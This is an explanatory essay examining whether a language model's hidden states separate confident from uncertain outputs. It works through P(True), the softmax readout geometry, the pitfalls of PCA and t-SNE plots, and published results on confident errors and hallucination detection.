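# Do a language model's hidden states separate confident from uncertain outputs?

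## The claim that confident and uncertain outputs occupy different regions

A large language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it turns everything written so far into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, and uses the last of these lists to compute a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Anyone who runs an open model can record its hidden states. A model often writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the hidden states are a natural place to look for signs of uncertainty. Researchers commonly compress them to two dimensions, plot one point per answer, and colour each point by the probability the model assigned to that answer. Answers with high and low probability often land in different parts of the plot, but it is less clear what this reveals about the model.

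Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make this claim directly in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning that criticises uncertainty quantification, the family of methods that attach a confidence score to a model's output. They argue that most of these methods amount to unsupervised clustering, which means sorting items into groups by similarity without reference to a right answer. Their evidence for P(True), a method in which the model rates its own answer as true or false, is one figure. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, questions from *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2019), a multiple-choice dataset in which each question requires combining facts. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the model's hidden states during the self-rating onto two dimensions.

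Chen and colleagues report that the cases with high P(True) form a dense cluster set apart from the cases with low P(True). They conclude that a high score means the answer lies near the centre of a region of belief inside the model, and that a low score marks an outlier. The model would then be measuring distance to that centre rather than judging whether the answer is correct, but the output layer does not compute P(True) as a distance to a centre. In the slides for their talk, they make the weaker claim that one can cluster the high and low samples using the hidden states. This claim is weaker because one can divide almost any spread of points into two groups, even a smooth gradient, whereas a cluster is a dense group with a sparse gap around it.

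Chen and colleagues leave out most of what a reader would need to tell whether the hidden states form clusters or a gradient. Their text and caption do not give the layer the hidden states come from, the token position, the number of questions, the cut-off between high and low P(True), or the share of the variance that the two plotted dimensions explain. They also report no measured distance to any centre and no silhouette score, a standard measure from -1 to 1 of how much closer points lie to their own group than to the nearest other one. The missing cut-off is particularly important because plotting only cases above 0.9 and below 0.1 could make a continuous spread look like two separate clusters.

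### From a question to a probability

The slides also contain a useful example. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model answers "Sydney" every time. The capital is Canberra.

To produce that answer, the model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the process as a running sum. At every token position, each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on that position alone. The hidden state is the running sum at one layer for one position.

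A language model produces one hidden state for each layer and position. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 64 layers, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), so a 60-token prompt produces 3,840 hidden states. *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing that uses the model as a reference size, lists 5,120 numbers per hidden state. A scatter plot normally shows only one hidden state per question. Hidden states from early layers are close to the input words and those from the last layers are close to the output, so "the model's hidden states" could mean very different things if no layer and position are given.

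After the final layer the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector of 5,120 numbers for each of roughly 152,000 vocabulary entries. The result is one score per token, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

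Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "Sydney" has a logit of 20 and "Canberra" has a logit of 18, "Sydney" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable. If all other tokens had zero probability, "Sydney" would have a probability of about 88% and "Canberra" about 12%. The difference of 2 is the log-odds of "Sydney" against "Canberra".

### What a projection keeps and what it loses

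We can't plot 5,120 dimensions directly, so the choice of projection matters. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) defines PCA as creating new uncorrelated variables that successively maximize variance. To plot a set of points this way, we subtract their average, find the direction along which they are most spread out, then find the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and use these two directions as axes.

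PCA does not use the P(True) values that colour the points. If points with high P(True) end up on one side of the plot, then P(True) is associated with one of the largest sources of variation in that set of hidden states. A perpendicular projection cannot increase the distance between points, so a clean gap in a PCA plot also exists in the full space. But two groups that overlap in the plot may be well apart in one of the 5,118 directions it leaves out. The variance explained is therefore worth reporting, because it measures how much of the spread the two plotted components capture, which could be 70% or only 8%.

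The other popular method, t-SNE, estimates how likely each pair of points is to be neighbours in the full space, then moves the points around on the page until the neighbour relations there match as well as possible. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours the method considers for each point. Points that are close in the full space tend to stay close on the page, but the sizes of groups and the distances between them mean little, and the method can show gaps that aren't in the data.

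Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the hidden state, instead of plotting the hidden states. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, a 2024 paper on what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned, uses the simplest kind, logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

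*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe results alongside t-SNE and PCA plots, though for hallucinated answers rather than unsure ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a small neural-network probe on layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.925. The paper also presents a t-SNE plot with "distinct clusters" as confirmation that the separation is genuine. The AUROC is much stronger evidence, because t-SNE can readily show gaps that aren't in the data. The PCA plots are also more relevant than the t-SNE plot, since PCA and linear probes both use linear directions in the hidden-state space.

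### Four ways to measure confidence

To colour the points, one needs a number for how confident the output is, and researchers use several.

Token probability is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. For a one-token answer, it is a single number, such as 0.9 for "Sydney". For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several measures in use, including the likelihood of the whole sequence, a version that corrects for length, and inverse perplexity. A weakness of this approach is that the score also depends on wording. A model that would write "Sydney" half the time and "It's Sydney" the other half appears unsure of the answer, although it is undecided only about phrasing.

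P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its own answer as a proposal and asked whether the proposal was (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability on the "true" option, and the model need not write anything. Later papers vary the recipe. Chen and colleagues take the probability of the token "True" and call one minus that number the uncertainty. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) asks for "Yes". *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) compares only the two relevant logits, taking the highest-scoring spelling of each word:

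P(True) = σ(logit of "True" − logit of "False"), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With this version a lead of 3 for "True" gives 0.95 and a deficit of 3 gives 0.05.

The distribution of P(True) depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models trained only to predict text, whose P(True) was typically close to 50% when the prompt had no worked examples. They also tested models further trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, whose multiple-choice probabilities were poorly calibrated until a simple correction made them less extreme. They note that such training tends to collapse a model's predictions towards whatever earned the most reward. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was also trained with reinforcement learning. If that pushed most of its P(True) values towards 0 or 1, there would be few intermediate cases, and a gap between two groups in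 the figure might reflect the distribution of scores more than any separate regions in the hidden states. A histogram of P(True) would have helped to check this, but Chen and colleagues do not give one.

Verbal confidence is what the model states, in words or as a number, when asked how sure it is. *The Confidence Manifold*, for instance, asks for a rating from 1 to 10 after the answer. Verbal confidence is distinct from P(True), although Chen and colleagues classify P(True) as a "verbalized" method. A model can write "9 out of 10" while the probabilities behind its answer are quite flat.

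Semantic entropy ignores what the model says about itself and looks at how far its answers scatter. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to the same question and put two answers in one group if each implies the other, so that "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" count as the same. They then compute the entropy over the groups:

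entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

Ten answers that all mean Sydney have a semantic entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. If six mean Sydney and four mean Canberra, and each answer has equal weight, the semantic entropy is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). The value describes the whole set of answers to a question, so a plot coloured by semantic entropy compares questions rather than individual answers.

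These measures of uncertainty often disagree about which outputs are uncertain, so a plot that clearly separates confident from uncertain outputs under one measure may separate them less clearly under another.

### Confidence and correctness

None of the four measures checks whether an answer is correct. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can give "Sydney" a token probability of 0.9, a P(True) of 0.95, a verbal confidence of 9 out of 10 and a semantic entropy of 0. In a scatter plot coloured by any of these measures, this error would appear among the confident answers, alongside the correct ones. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy targets answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample and does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

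In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make confident errors on questions they have shown they can answer. They kept only trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them again after a slightly different preamble, such as one in the voice of a child with a school project, and collected the new mistakes. In terms of the example, the model reliably answers Canberra when asked plainly but answers Sydney to the child. For each measure of certainty, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and between 10% and 40% of the mistakes still counted as certain. About 20% of the mistakes had a first-token probability above 0.5 in the base version of Mistral-7B, and of 0.9 or more in the instruction-tuned version. This count excludes confident errors that a model makes because it never learned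 the right answer. *HACK* (2025) builds on the same idea and sorts errors along two separate axes, certainty and knowledge.

Still, confidence and correctness are clearly related. Farquhar and colleagues tested methods of detecting wrong answers on 30 combinations of tasks and models. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a probe on the final hidden state. Kadavath and colleagues found that when their largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than the model's answers in general.

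Chen and colleagues' last step, from clusters in the hidden states to the conclusion that the model is not judging factual correctness, is hard to accept. The caption and text of their figure sort the points by P(True) but do not report which answers were right. The plot would look the same if 95% of the confident cluster were correct or if 55% were. They consider the objection that uncertainty is supposed to measure belief rather than truth, and grant that the distinction is valid in theory, but respond that a safety tool is only useful if it separates right outputs from wrong ones. That is a fair requirement for a safety tool, but it does not bear on what the hidden states encode.

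*The Confidence Manifold* tests how well the geometry of hidden states identifies correct answers without labels. An uncertainty score based on clusters reached an AUROC of only 0.523 on GPT-2, 0.534 on Mistral-7B and 0.557 on a small Llama model, while the best probes trained with labels reached 0.757, 0.890 and 0.881. Any clusters the hidden states form on their own in these models are therefore close to useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

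### Three questions about the same picture

A reader could reasonably ask whether a plot like the one for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct shows any grouping at all. Answering this geometric question requires stating the layer, position and cut-off, measuring the separation, and checking that few points fall in the middle of the range.

Even if the grouping is real, it may only reflect the output probability. The model computes P(True) from its last hidden state at the position where it is about to write "True" or "False", so that hidden state has to differ between high and low scores. To show that a model encodes uncertainty in some further sense, researchers would have to find information about uncertainty in the hidden states that is not already in the output. This is possible in principle. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers passed the hidden states of middle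 layers through the unembedding matrix and recovered facts that the model had been told to keep secret, which suggests that middle layers hold some information that never reaches the final logits. In the Sydney case, the equivalent finding would be signs of uncertainty in the middle layers of a model whose output shows none.

Even if a probe finds such a trace, the rest of the network may not use it. To test whether it does, one has to change the hidden states while the model runs, for example by adding a vector that points from the confident cases towards the uncertain ones, and see whether the model then hedges, declines to answer, or still writes "Sydney".

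## What the mathematics of the output layer guarantees

A model calculates P(True) from its last hidden state in a few steps, so some of the patterns in a plot of that state follow from the arithmetic, regardless of what the model has learned.

Take the position at which the model is about to write "True" or "False". Let n be the last hidden state there, after the final rescaling, and let u(w) be the unembedding vector of token w. The logit of w is the inner product n · u(w), which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. (Qwen2.5, like many models, adds no constant to it.) Softmax then gives

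log p(True) = n · u(True) − log Z

log p(False) = n · u(False) − log Z

where Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. Z is the same in both lines, so it drops out when we subtract one from the other:

log-odds = log [p(True) / p(False)] = n · r, where r = u(True) − u(False)

The vector r is the readout direction. Moving the hidden state along r changes the log-odds of "True" against "False", while moving it at right angles to r does not. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) goes through the same steps for "queen" against "king" and points out that adding a threshold turns the inner product into a linear classifier.

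Suppose we sort cases by the two-token version of P(True), which is σ(n · r), and cut at some value c. The boundary is the set of hidden states where

n · r = log [c / (1 − c)]

The right-hand side is a constant for any given cut: 0 for a cut at 0.5, about 2.2 for a cut at 0.9 and about −2.2 for a cut at 0.1. The boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to r in 5,120 dimensions, and it separates every case above the cut from every case below it. This would hold even for an untrained network with random weights, as long as the two unembedding vectors differ. A linear probe on n can reach an AUROC of 1 at telling high from low P(True) by using r as its weights, and we would learn nothing about the model from that score.

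When a plot leaves out cases with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the resulting gap has a width of at least 4.4 divided by the length of r, by the same arithmetic.

None of this requires the tokens to be related to truth. With the "(A)" and "(B)" options of Kadavath and colleagues, the readout direction is the difference between the output-layer vectors for two letters, and it is the same for a chemistry question with options A and B.

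### Normalisation and the rest of the vocabulary

The derivation uses the hidden state after the final normalisation, and a researcher may have saved it before. Qwen2.5 uses a normalisation called RMSNorm. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, describe it geometrically: it projects every hidden state onto a sphere of radius √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which usually stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. For a hidden state x before this step,

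log-odds = √d × (x · r′) / |x|

where |x| is the length of x, and r′ is r with each coordinate multiplied by its gain. The cut at 0.5 is still flat, because the log-odds are 0 exactly when x · r′ is 0. The cut at 0.9 is a cone around r′. Two hidden states can have the same x · r′ while one is twice as long as the other. If the shorter one has log-odds of 4, the longer one has log-odds of 2, and their P(True) values are 0.98 and 0.88. So a plot of unnormalised hidden states can mix up cases on either side of 0.9 even though a flat boundary separates them at 0.5.

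Older models often use LayerNorm, which begins by removing the part of the hidden state that is the same in every coordinate. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that a trained model's hidden states have almost no such part on average, so removing it changes little. But LayerNorm usually also adds a learned constant, which can bend even the boundary at 0.5.

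A larger qualification concerns the score itself. Chen and colleagues use the probability of "True" among all tokens rather than its share against "False". If m is the combined probability of "True" and "False", then

p(True) = m × σ(n · r)

When m is 0.98, the two scores are almost the same. When m is 0.4, a two-token P(True) of 0.95 becomes 0.38, which looks like a rejection although "True" is 19 times as probable as "False". Such a low m can easily occur in practice. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) tests 34 ways of estimating the confidence of models that take both images and text. One of them searches the reply for a "True" or "False" token, since the first token may be formatting or the start of a reasoning trace.

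With the full vocabulary, the boundary is generally curved, but the region above any cut c is still convex, so a straight line between two hidden states in the region stays inside it. This is because p(True) is at least c exactly when the sum of exp(n · (u(w) − u(True))) over all other tokens w is at most (1 − c)/c, and that sum is a convex function of n. The region below the cut need not be convex. It can contain hidden states that lead to "False", to a line break or to the first word of an explanation, so a group of cases with low P(True) may have little in common.

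### Inner products and distances

Chen and colleagues interpret a high P(True) as closeness to the centre of a cluster of beliefs. The model computes an inner product, but a distance might still rank the cases in the same order. For two centres a and b,

|n − b|² − |n − a|² = 2n · (a − b) + |b|² − |a|²

Subtracting the squared distance between n and a from the squared distance between n and b cancels the length of n and leaves twice the inner product of n and a − b, plus a constant. If a − b points in the same direction as r, this difference ranks the cases exactly as P(True) does. If the centres a and b also have equal length, P(True) is 0.5 when n is equally far from both.

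These conditions are not enough for the distance to a single centre that Chen and colleagues describe. That distance ranks the cases correctly if all hidden states are equally long and the centre lies along the readout direction. RMSNorm makes the hidden states equally long before the gain is applied, but the centre need not lie along the readout direction. It is the average of the confident cases, so it also reflects other things, such as the subjects of those questions.

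Ranking hidden states by their distance from the centre of the confident cases can give a different order from ranking them by P(True). In a simplified example that ignores normalisation, each hidden state has two coordinates, the log-odds and a topic coordinate, and the confident cases are centred at (3, 0). A case at (0, 0) has a P(True) of 0.5 and lies 3 units from the centre. A case at (3, 6) has a P(True) of 0.95 and lies 6 units away, as does a case at (9, 0), whose P(True) is 0.9999. Ranking by distance would make the undecided case the most confident of the three.

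There is some evidence that language models move towards a nearest-centre rule, which picks the class whose average hidden state is closest. Image classifiers trained for long enough show neural collapse, in which the last hidden states of each class converge to their average, the averages line up with the output weights, and picking the largest logit becomes the same as applying the nearest-centre rule. The usual conditions for neural collapse are a small number of balanced classes, unambiguous labels, and training well past the point of zero error. Wu and Papyan (2024) note in *Linguistic Collapse* that language modelling meets none of these conditions. They trained small models of 3.4 to 205 million parameters on synthetic children's stories, treating each next token as a class. The averages did not align with the output weights, but the nearest-centre rule picked the same token as the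 model far more often than chance, and agreement rose with model size and training. These results give the clustering account some support as an approximation. However, they concern which token the model picks, not how probable that token is, and Wu and Papyan did not study instruction-tuned models.

A model can be built to compute its probabilities from distances. *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the probability of each token proportional to 1/dᵏ, where d is the distance from the hidden state to that token's vector and k is a chosen exponent. With two tokens and k = 2, a hidden state at distance 1 from "True" and 3 from "False" gives "True" a probability of 0.9. The probability reaches 1 when the hidden state equals the token's vector, whereas an ordinary softmax would need an infinite logit. Baek and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2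 this way, and *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) extends the method to other kinds of distance. Chen and colleagues' description would fit such a model well, but Qwen2.5 has an ordinary softmax output.

I think the most serious problem for the distance account is that a model's behaviour does not determine the distances between its hidden states. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that we can apply any invertible linear change of coordinates to the hidden states and compensate for it downstream without changing any output. For example, we can stretch the topic coordinate tenfold and divide the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten. This changes the distances to any centre, but all inner products stay the same, and so does P(True). Picozzi also compared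 how ten models order pairs of texts from near to far. The average rank agreement was 0.88 for distances between output distributions and 0.61 for distances between last-layer hidden states.

### When PCA shows the boundary

The flat boundary exists in the full space, but a PCA plot may not show it. Suppose the hidden states vary along three uncorrelated axes and hardly at all in other directions. One axis is the readout direction r, which has length 1, and the variance along it is 4. The other two reflect the topic of the question and have variances of 25 and 9. The first two principal components are then the topic axes, which explain 34/38, or 89%, of the variance. If the log-odds centre on 0, P(True) varies widely, with most values between 0.02 and 0.98. But if topic is unrelated to the verdict, the colours in the plot are thoroughly mixed, because the boundary lies across the third component,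 which the plot leaves out.

If the readout variance rises to 100, the readout direction becomes the first component, with 75% of the variance, and the boundary runs vertically through the plot with one colour on each side. The hidden states can still form a single cloud. If the log-odds follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, the hidden states are densest where P(True) is 0.5, but only 17% of them have a P(True) between 0.1 and 0.9, because that range covers only 4.4 units of log-odds. The other 83% get one of the two extreme colours, which makes the single cloud look like two groups.

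Leaving out the middle cases can also make the boundary visible. Suppose the readout variance is again 4 and we keep only the cases with probabilities above 0.9 or below 0.1, which are about 27% of them if the log-odds follow a bell curve. The readout variance of the remaining cases is about 11, which is larger than the variance of 9 along the smaller topic axis. The readout direction is now the second component, so the plot shows two groups with an empty band between them, although the hidden states are unchanged.

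In a real model the readout direction rarely coincides with a principal component. The share of the variance in log-odds that a two-component plot captures is

share = [λ₁(v₁ · r)² + λ₂(v₂ · r)²] / Σ λₖ(vₖ · r)²

where vₖ is the k-th component, scaled to length 1, λₖ is the variance along it, and the sum runs over all components. With variances of 25, 9 and 4, tilting r by 17 degrees from the third component towards the first raises the share from 0 to 37%, enough for a visible colour gradient. Something similar happens when topic and verdict go together, say because the model rejects most of its own answers about chemistry. The plot would then separate subjects as much as verdicts. Anyone with the model's weights can compute this share, and it would be more informative than the total variance explained.

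PCA depends on the choice of coordinates, as distance does. Stretching the readout axis by a factor of 5 and shrinking r by the same factor raises the variance along that axis from 4 to 100 and leaves every output unchanged. Whether a PCA plot shows the boundary can therefore change even when the model's behaviour does not.

### Verdict and doubt

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" and then assigns that answer a two-token P(True) of 0.03. This indicates low confidence in "Sydney" but high confidence in the verdict "False", which has a probability of 0.97. Chen and colleagues' uncertainty score, one minus P(True), is also 0.97, close to its maximum of 1.

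Doubt about the verdict is better measured by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.20 when P(True) is either 0.95 or 0.05, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when P(True) is 0.5. Along the readout direction, uncertainty is therefore highest in the middle and falls towards both ends. A plot that separates high from low P(True) may be separating confident "True" answers from confident "False" ones, or simply one next token from another. We would get an equally sharp boundary if we had the model reply "True" or "False" to whether a sentence is in French. The uncertain cases lie between the two groups, and a plot of the extremes omits them.

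How many cases count as hesitant also depends on the scale of the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues corrected their preference-trained models with a temperature of 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5. Applied to P(True), this would turn 0.99 into 0.86, and a case would need an original score of 0.996 to stay above 0.9. The points in a plot would change colour considerably without moving.

With more than two possible answers, uncertainty corresponds even less to a single direction in the hidden space. For example, a model choosing among "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" could have three confident hidden states, each giving a logit of 4 to a different city and 0 to the other two. Each state has an output entropy of 0.18 nats. The average of the three states gives every city the same logit, so its entropy is 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three options. No linear boundary can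 separate the three confident states from this uncertain one, because any linear score of the average state equals the average of the three states' scores.

Normalisation allows an exception to this. The average of three points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so the hidden state for an uncertain output must make up the missing length in directions that don't favour any of the three cities. If a trained model always uses the same direction for this, a flat cut could separate uncertain states from confident ones. Some models contain neurons that seem to regulate confidence through the length of the hidden state, but the output layer does not require them.

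In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a case with many possible next tokens. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random integers drawn from a bell curve, and the model came to predict the next integer with roughly the right mean and spread. As the spread grew from 20 to 200, which raises the entropy, the hidden states followed a curve rather than a straight line, and they followed another curve as the mean changed. A linear probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 did worse when tested on means further from those values. The entropy of a distribution over a thousand numbers has no single readout direction like the one a two-token verdict has by construction.

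### Distances that follow the output

If ordinary distance is a poor guide to confidence, one can define closeness by the output instead. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, treat two hidden states as close when they lead to similar probabilities, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The central quantity is log Z, viewed as a function of the hidden state. Its gradient is the average of all unembedding vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and its second derivative is their covariance. For a small step δ this gives

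KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Cov(u) δ

When only "True" and "False" have any probability, the right-hand side becomes ½ p(1 − p)(δ · r)², where p is P(True). A small step along r therefore changes the output about 25 times as much at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 2.2 units of log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 takes 4.6. As a result, near-certain cases are spread widely in an ordinary scatter plot, and doubtful ones fall in a narrow strip.

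Park and colleagues also show that the point halfway between two hidden states favours tokens that are reasonably likely under both, rather than giving an equal mixture of their outputs. In their example, moving from a context where the next word is "Paris" to one where it is "Berlin" raises the probability of words such as "the" and "called" in between. The same could happen between a confident "True" and a confident "False". Suppose the logits of "True", "False" and a line break are 10, 0 and 6 in one hidden state and 0, 10 and 6 in the other. The line break has a probability of about 2% in each, but 58% at the midpoint. The two-token P(True) there is exactly 0.5, which looks like doubt about the verdict, although the model would most likely write a line break.

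Unembedding vectors also encode information about token probability. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) averaged each token's probability over thousands of texts and used linear regression to predict the logarithm of that average from the token's unembedding vector. The regression explained 86% to 89% of the variation in log average probability in four GPT-style models. They derive this relationship from softmax. A token's average logit is the inner product of its unembedding vector and the average hidden state, so the vectors of common tokens tend to lie further along the direction of that average state. Editing a token's vector along the direction fitted by the regression changed the token's average probability by up to a factor of 20, close to the amount they intended.

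Their PCA plot of GPT-2, coloured by probability, resembles a plot of confident and uncertain answers, but each point is a word or word piece in the vocabulary. The plot shows that the model encodes which tokens are common, which is different from how sure it is about Sydney. The finding matters for P(True) mainly because a model may favour "True" over "False" across all questions, in which case the average hidden state has positive log-odds. PCA subtracts that average, so the boundary at P(True) = 0.5 may not pass through the middle of the plot.

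### What would not be guaranteed

The derivation covers only one layer, and Lee and colleagues warn against extending such results to the layers before it. An earlier hidden state still has to pass through nonlinear attention and feed-forward blocks, which can bring in information from other positions. Two cases could have nearly identical hidden states at layer 10 and end in opposite verdicts. Separation at layer 10 or 30 of a 64-layer model would therefore be a real finding, while separation at layer 63 would be less surprising because only one layer remains.

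One can use the derivative of the later layers to predict how a small change in a hidden state will change the output. Picozzi did this for 11 models at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of their depth, and the predicted change closely matched the measured change in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt. But the derivative differs from prompt to prompt, so each prompt has its own local readout direction, and there may be no single direction that works for all of them.

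What a linear probe finds in the middle layers also depends on how one defines the property. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on a model trained on Othello games. Linear probes told black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but told the current player's discs from the opponent's with up to 99% accuracy. Similarly, a layer might separate "True" from "False" well but firm verdicts from hesitant ones badly, or the reverse.

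The mathematics does not guarantee separation at earlier tokens either. At the last word of the question, the model has no answer to rate yet, and its next token will be neither "True" nor "False". If the hidden states at that point already differ between answers that later get high and low P(True), the difference could reflect whether the model can answer correctly, but it could equally reflect the question's subject or length.

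Changing the reply format gives another test. If the prompt lists "(A) False" and "(B) True" instead of the reverse, the readout direction for "true" flips because it follows the letters, but a representation of whether the answer is right should stay the same. Using the words "Yes" and "No" instead is a similar test. *All or None* (2024) proves that the readout directions of two token pairs are parallel, within the part of the space that matters for the model's predictions, exactly when their log-odds are proportional across all contexts. The log-odds of "True"/"False" and "Yes"/"No" need not be proportional, so a direction that works for both pairs would be informative.

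Even at the last layer and the final position, the output layer's arithmetic would not guarantee some results. These include a sparse gap in the log-odds when all cases are plotted, not just the extremes, and a single linear boundary that separates hesitant verdicts from firm ones in both directions. Perhaps the most useful result would be a signal that remains when token probability is held fixed. One test would take only answers with a P(True) between 0.94 and 0.96, some correct and others confident errors like "Sydney", and check whether a probe can still tell them apart. The hidden states in such a set hardly vary along the readout direction, so the probe would have to use information from other directions.

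## What two-dimensional projections of real models show

Researchers often colour the points in projections of hidden states by something other than the model's confidence, such as whether an answer is right or whether the model declined to answer. Two plots can therefore look alike even though their groups represent different things, and the choice of model, layer, token position and colouring matters.

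Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) published some of the early projections in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, though they used three dimensions rather than two. They gave three instruction-tuned models of 11 to 30 billion parameters a passage and a question. When the passage did not contain the answer, the models often made one up. For each question, the researchers projected the last-layer hidden state at the first generated token onto three principal components. They coloured the points by whether the question was answerable, unanswerable and declined, or unanswerable but answered anyway. The declined questions lay well apart from the answerable ones, and the unanswerable questions that the model tried to answer lay in between. The researchers interpreted this middle position as a sign of the models' inherent uncertainty.

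It is not very surprising that the declined questions separate in the last layer, where different next tokens require different hidden states. The middle group is more interesting because the model answered these questions just as it did the answerable ones. But the group's position could also come from the output probabilities. When the researchers kept more of the model's candidate replies, instead of only the best one, they found a refusal among them more often. If a model gives "unanswerable" a probability of 30% and its invented answer 70%, its hidden state should lie somewhere between those for a firm refusal and a firm answer. Colouring the points by the probability of declining would show whether anything else sets the middle group apart.

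A second result is harder to explain by the output alone. The researchers scored how well each model recognised unanswerable questions using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. On questions that people had typed into Google, the 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2 scored 13.8 with an ordinary prompt and 83.9 with a prompt mentioning that a question might be unanswerable. A linear classifier trained on its hidden states scored 87.3 without the hint and 87.9 with it. The hint therefore changed the model's behaviour far more than it changed how well answerability could be read from the hidden states.

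### Associated and unassociated errors

Answerability depends on whether a passage contains the answer, but a model answering from memory has no passage, and its wrong answers can arise in different ways. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sorted wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject of the question. They took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is". LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, completed each sentence with its most probable answer.

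Information about the person reaches the end of the sentence through attention. The researchers blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A large change means that the answer relied on the name. They used the average change among the correct answers as a threshold, and classified wrong answers above it as associated errors and those below it as unassociated errors.

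Cheang and colleagues use Barack Obama as an example. "Obama" and "Chicago" often appear together in training data, so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". This is an associated error because it draws on something the model has learned about Obama. Naming Sydney as the capital of Australia is probably another. If the model makes up a birthplace for someone it has learned nothing about, the name has little effect on the answer and the error is unassociated.

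LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so about 16% of its errors were associated. That share depends on a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The threshold is an average over correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it and would also count as "unassociated" under the same rule.

The researchers then compared the hidden states at the last token of the sentence, just before the answer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers, the average similarity within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 of 32, it had fallen to about 0.2 within the correct answers and within the associated errors, but only to about 0.5 within the unassociated errors. In a t-SNE plot of the same layer, the unassociated errors formed a separate cluster, while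 the associated errors were scattered among the correct answers.

Since t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, the silhouette scores are better evidence. Compared with correct answers, unassociated errors scored 0.397 and associated errors scored 0.002. The contrast was almost the same for Mistral-7B, with scores of 0.327 and −0.001.

The silhouette score of 0.397 could come from one fairly compact group and one very loose one, rather than two compact clusters. Suppose the distance between two hidden states is one minus their cosine similarity, and that unassociated errors and correct answers are at right angles on average. An unassociated error is then on average 0.5 from its own group and 1 from the other, which gives a silhouette score of 0.5. A correct answer is on average 0.8 from its own group and 1 from the other, which gives 0.2. Weighted by the number of cases, these scores average 0.40, close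 to the reported value.

The researchers also tested how well several scores tell errors from correct answers. For LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROC values were:

| Score | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

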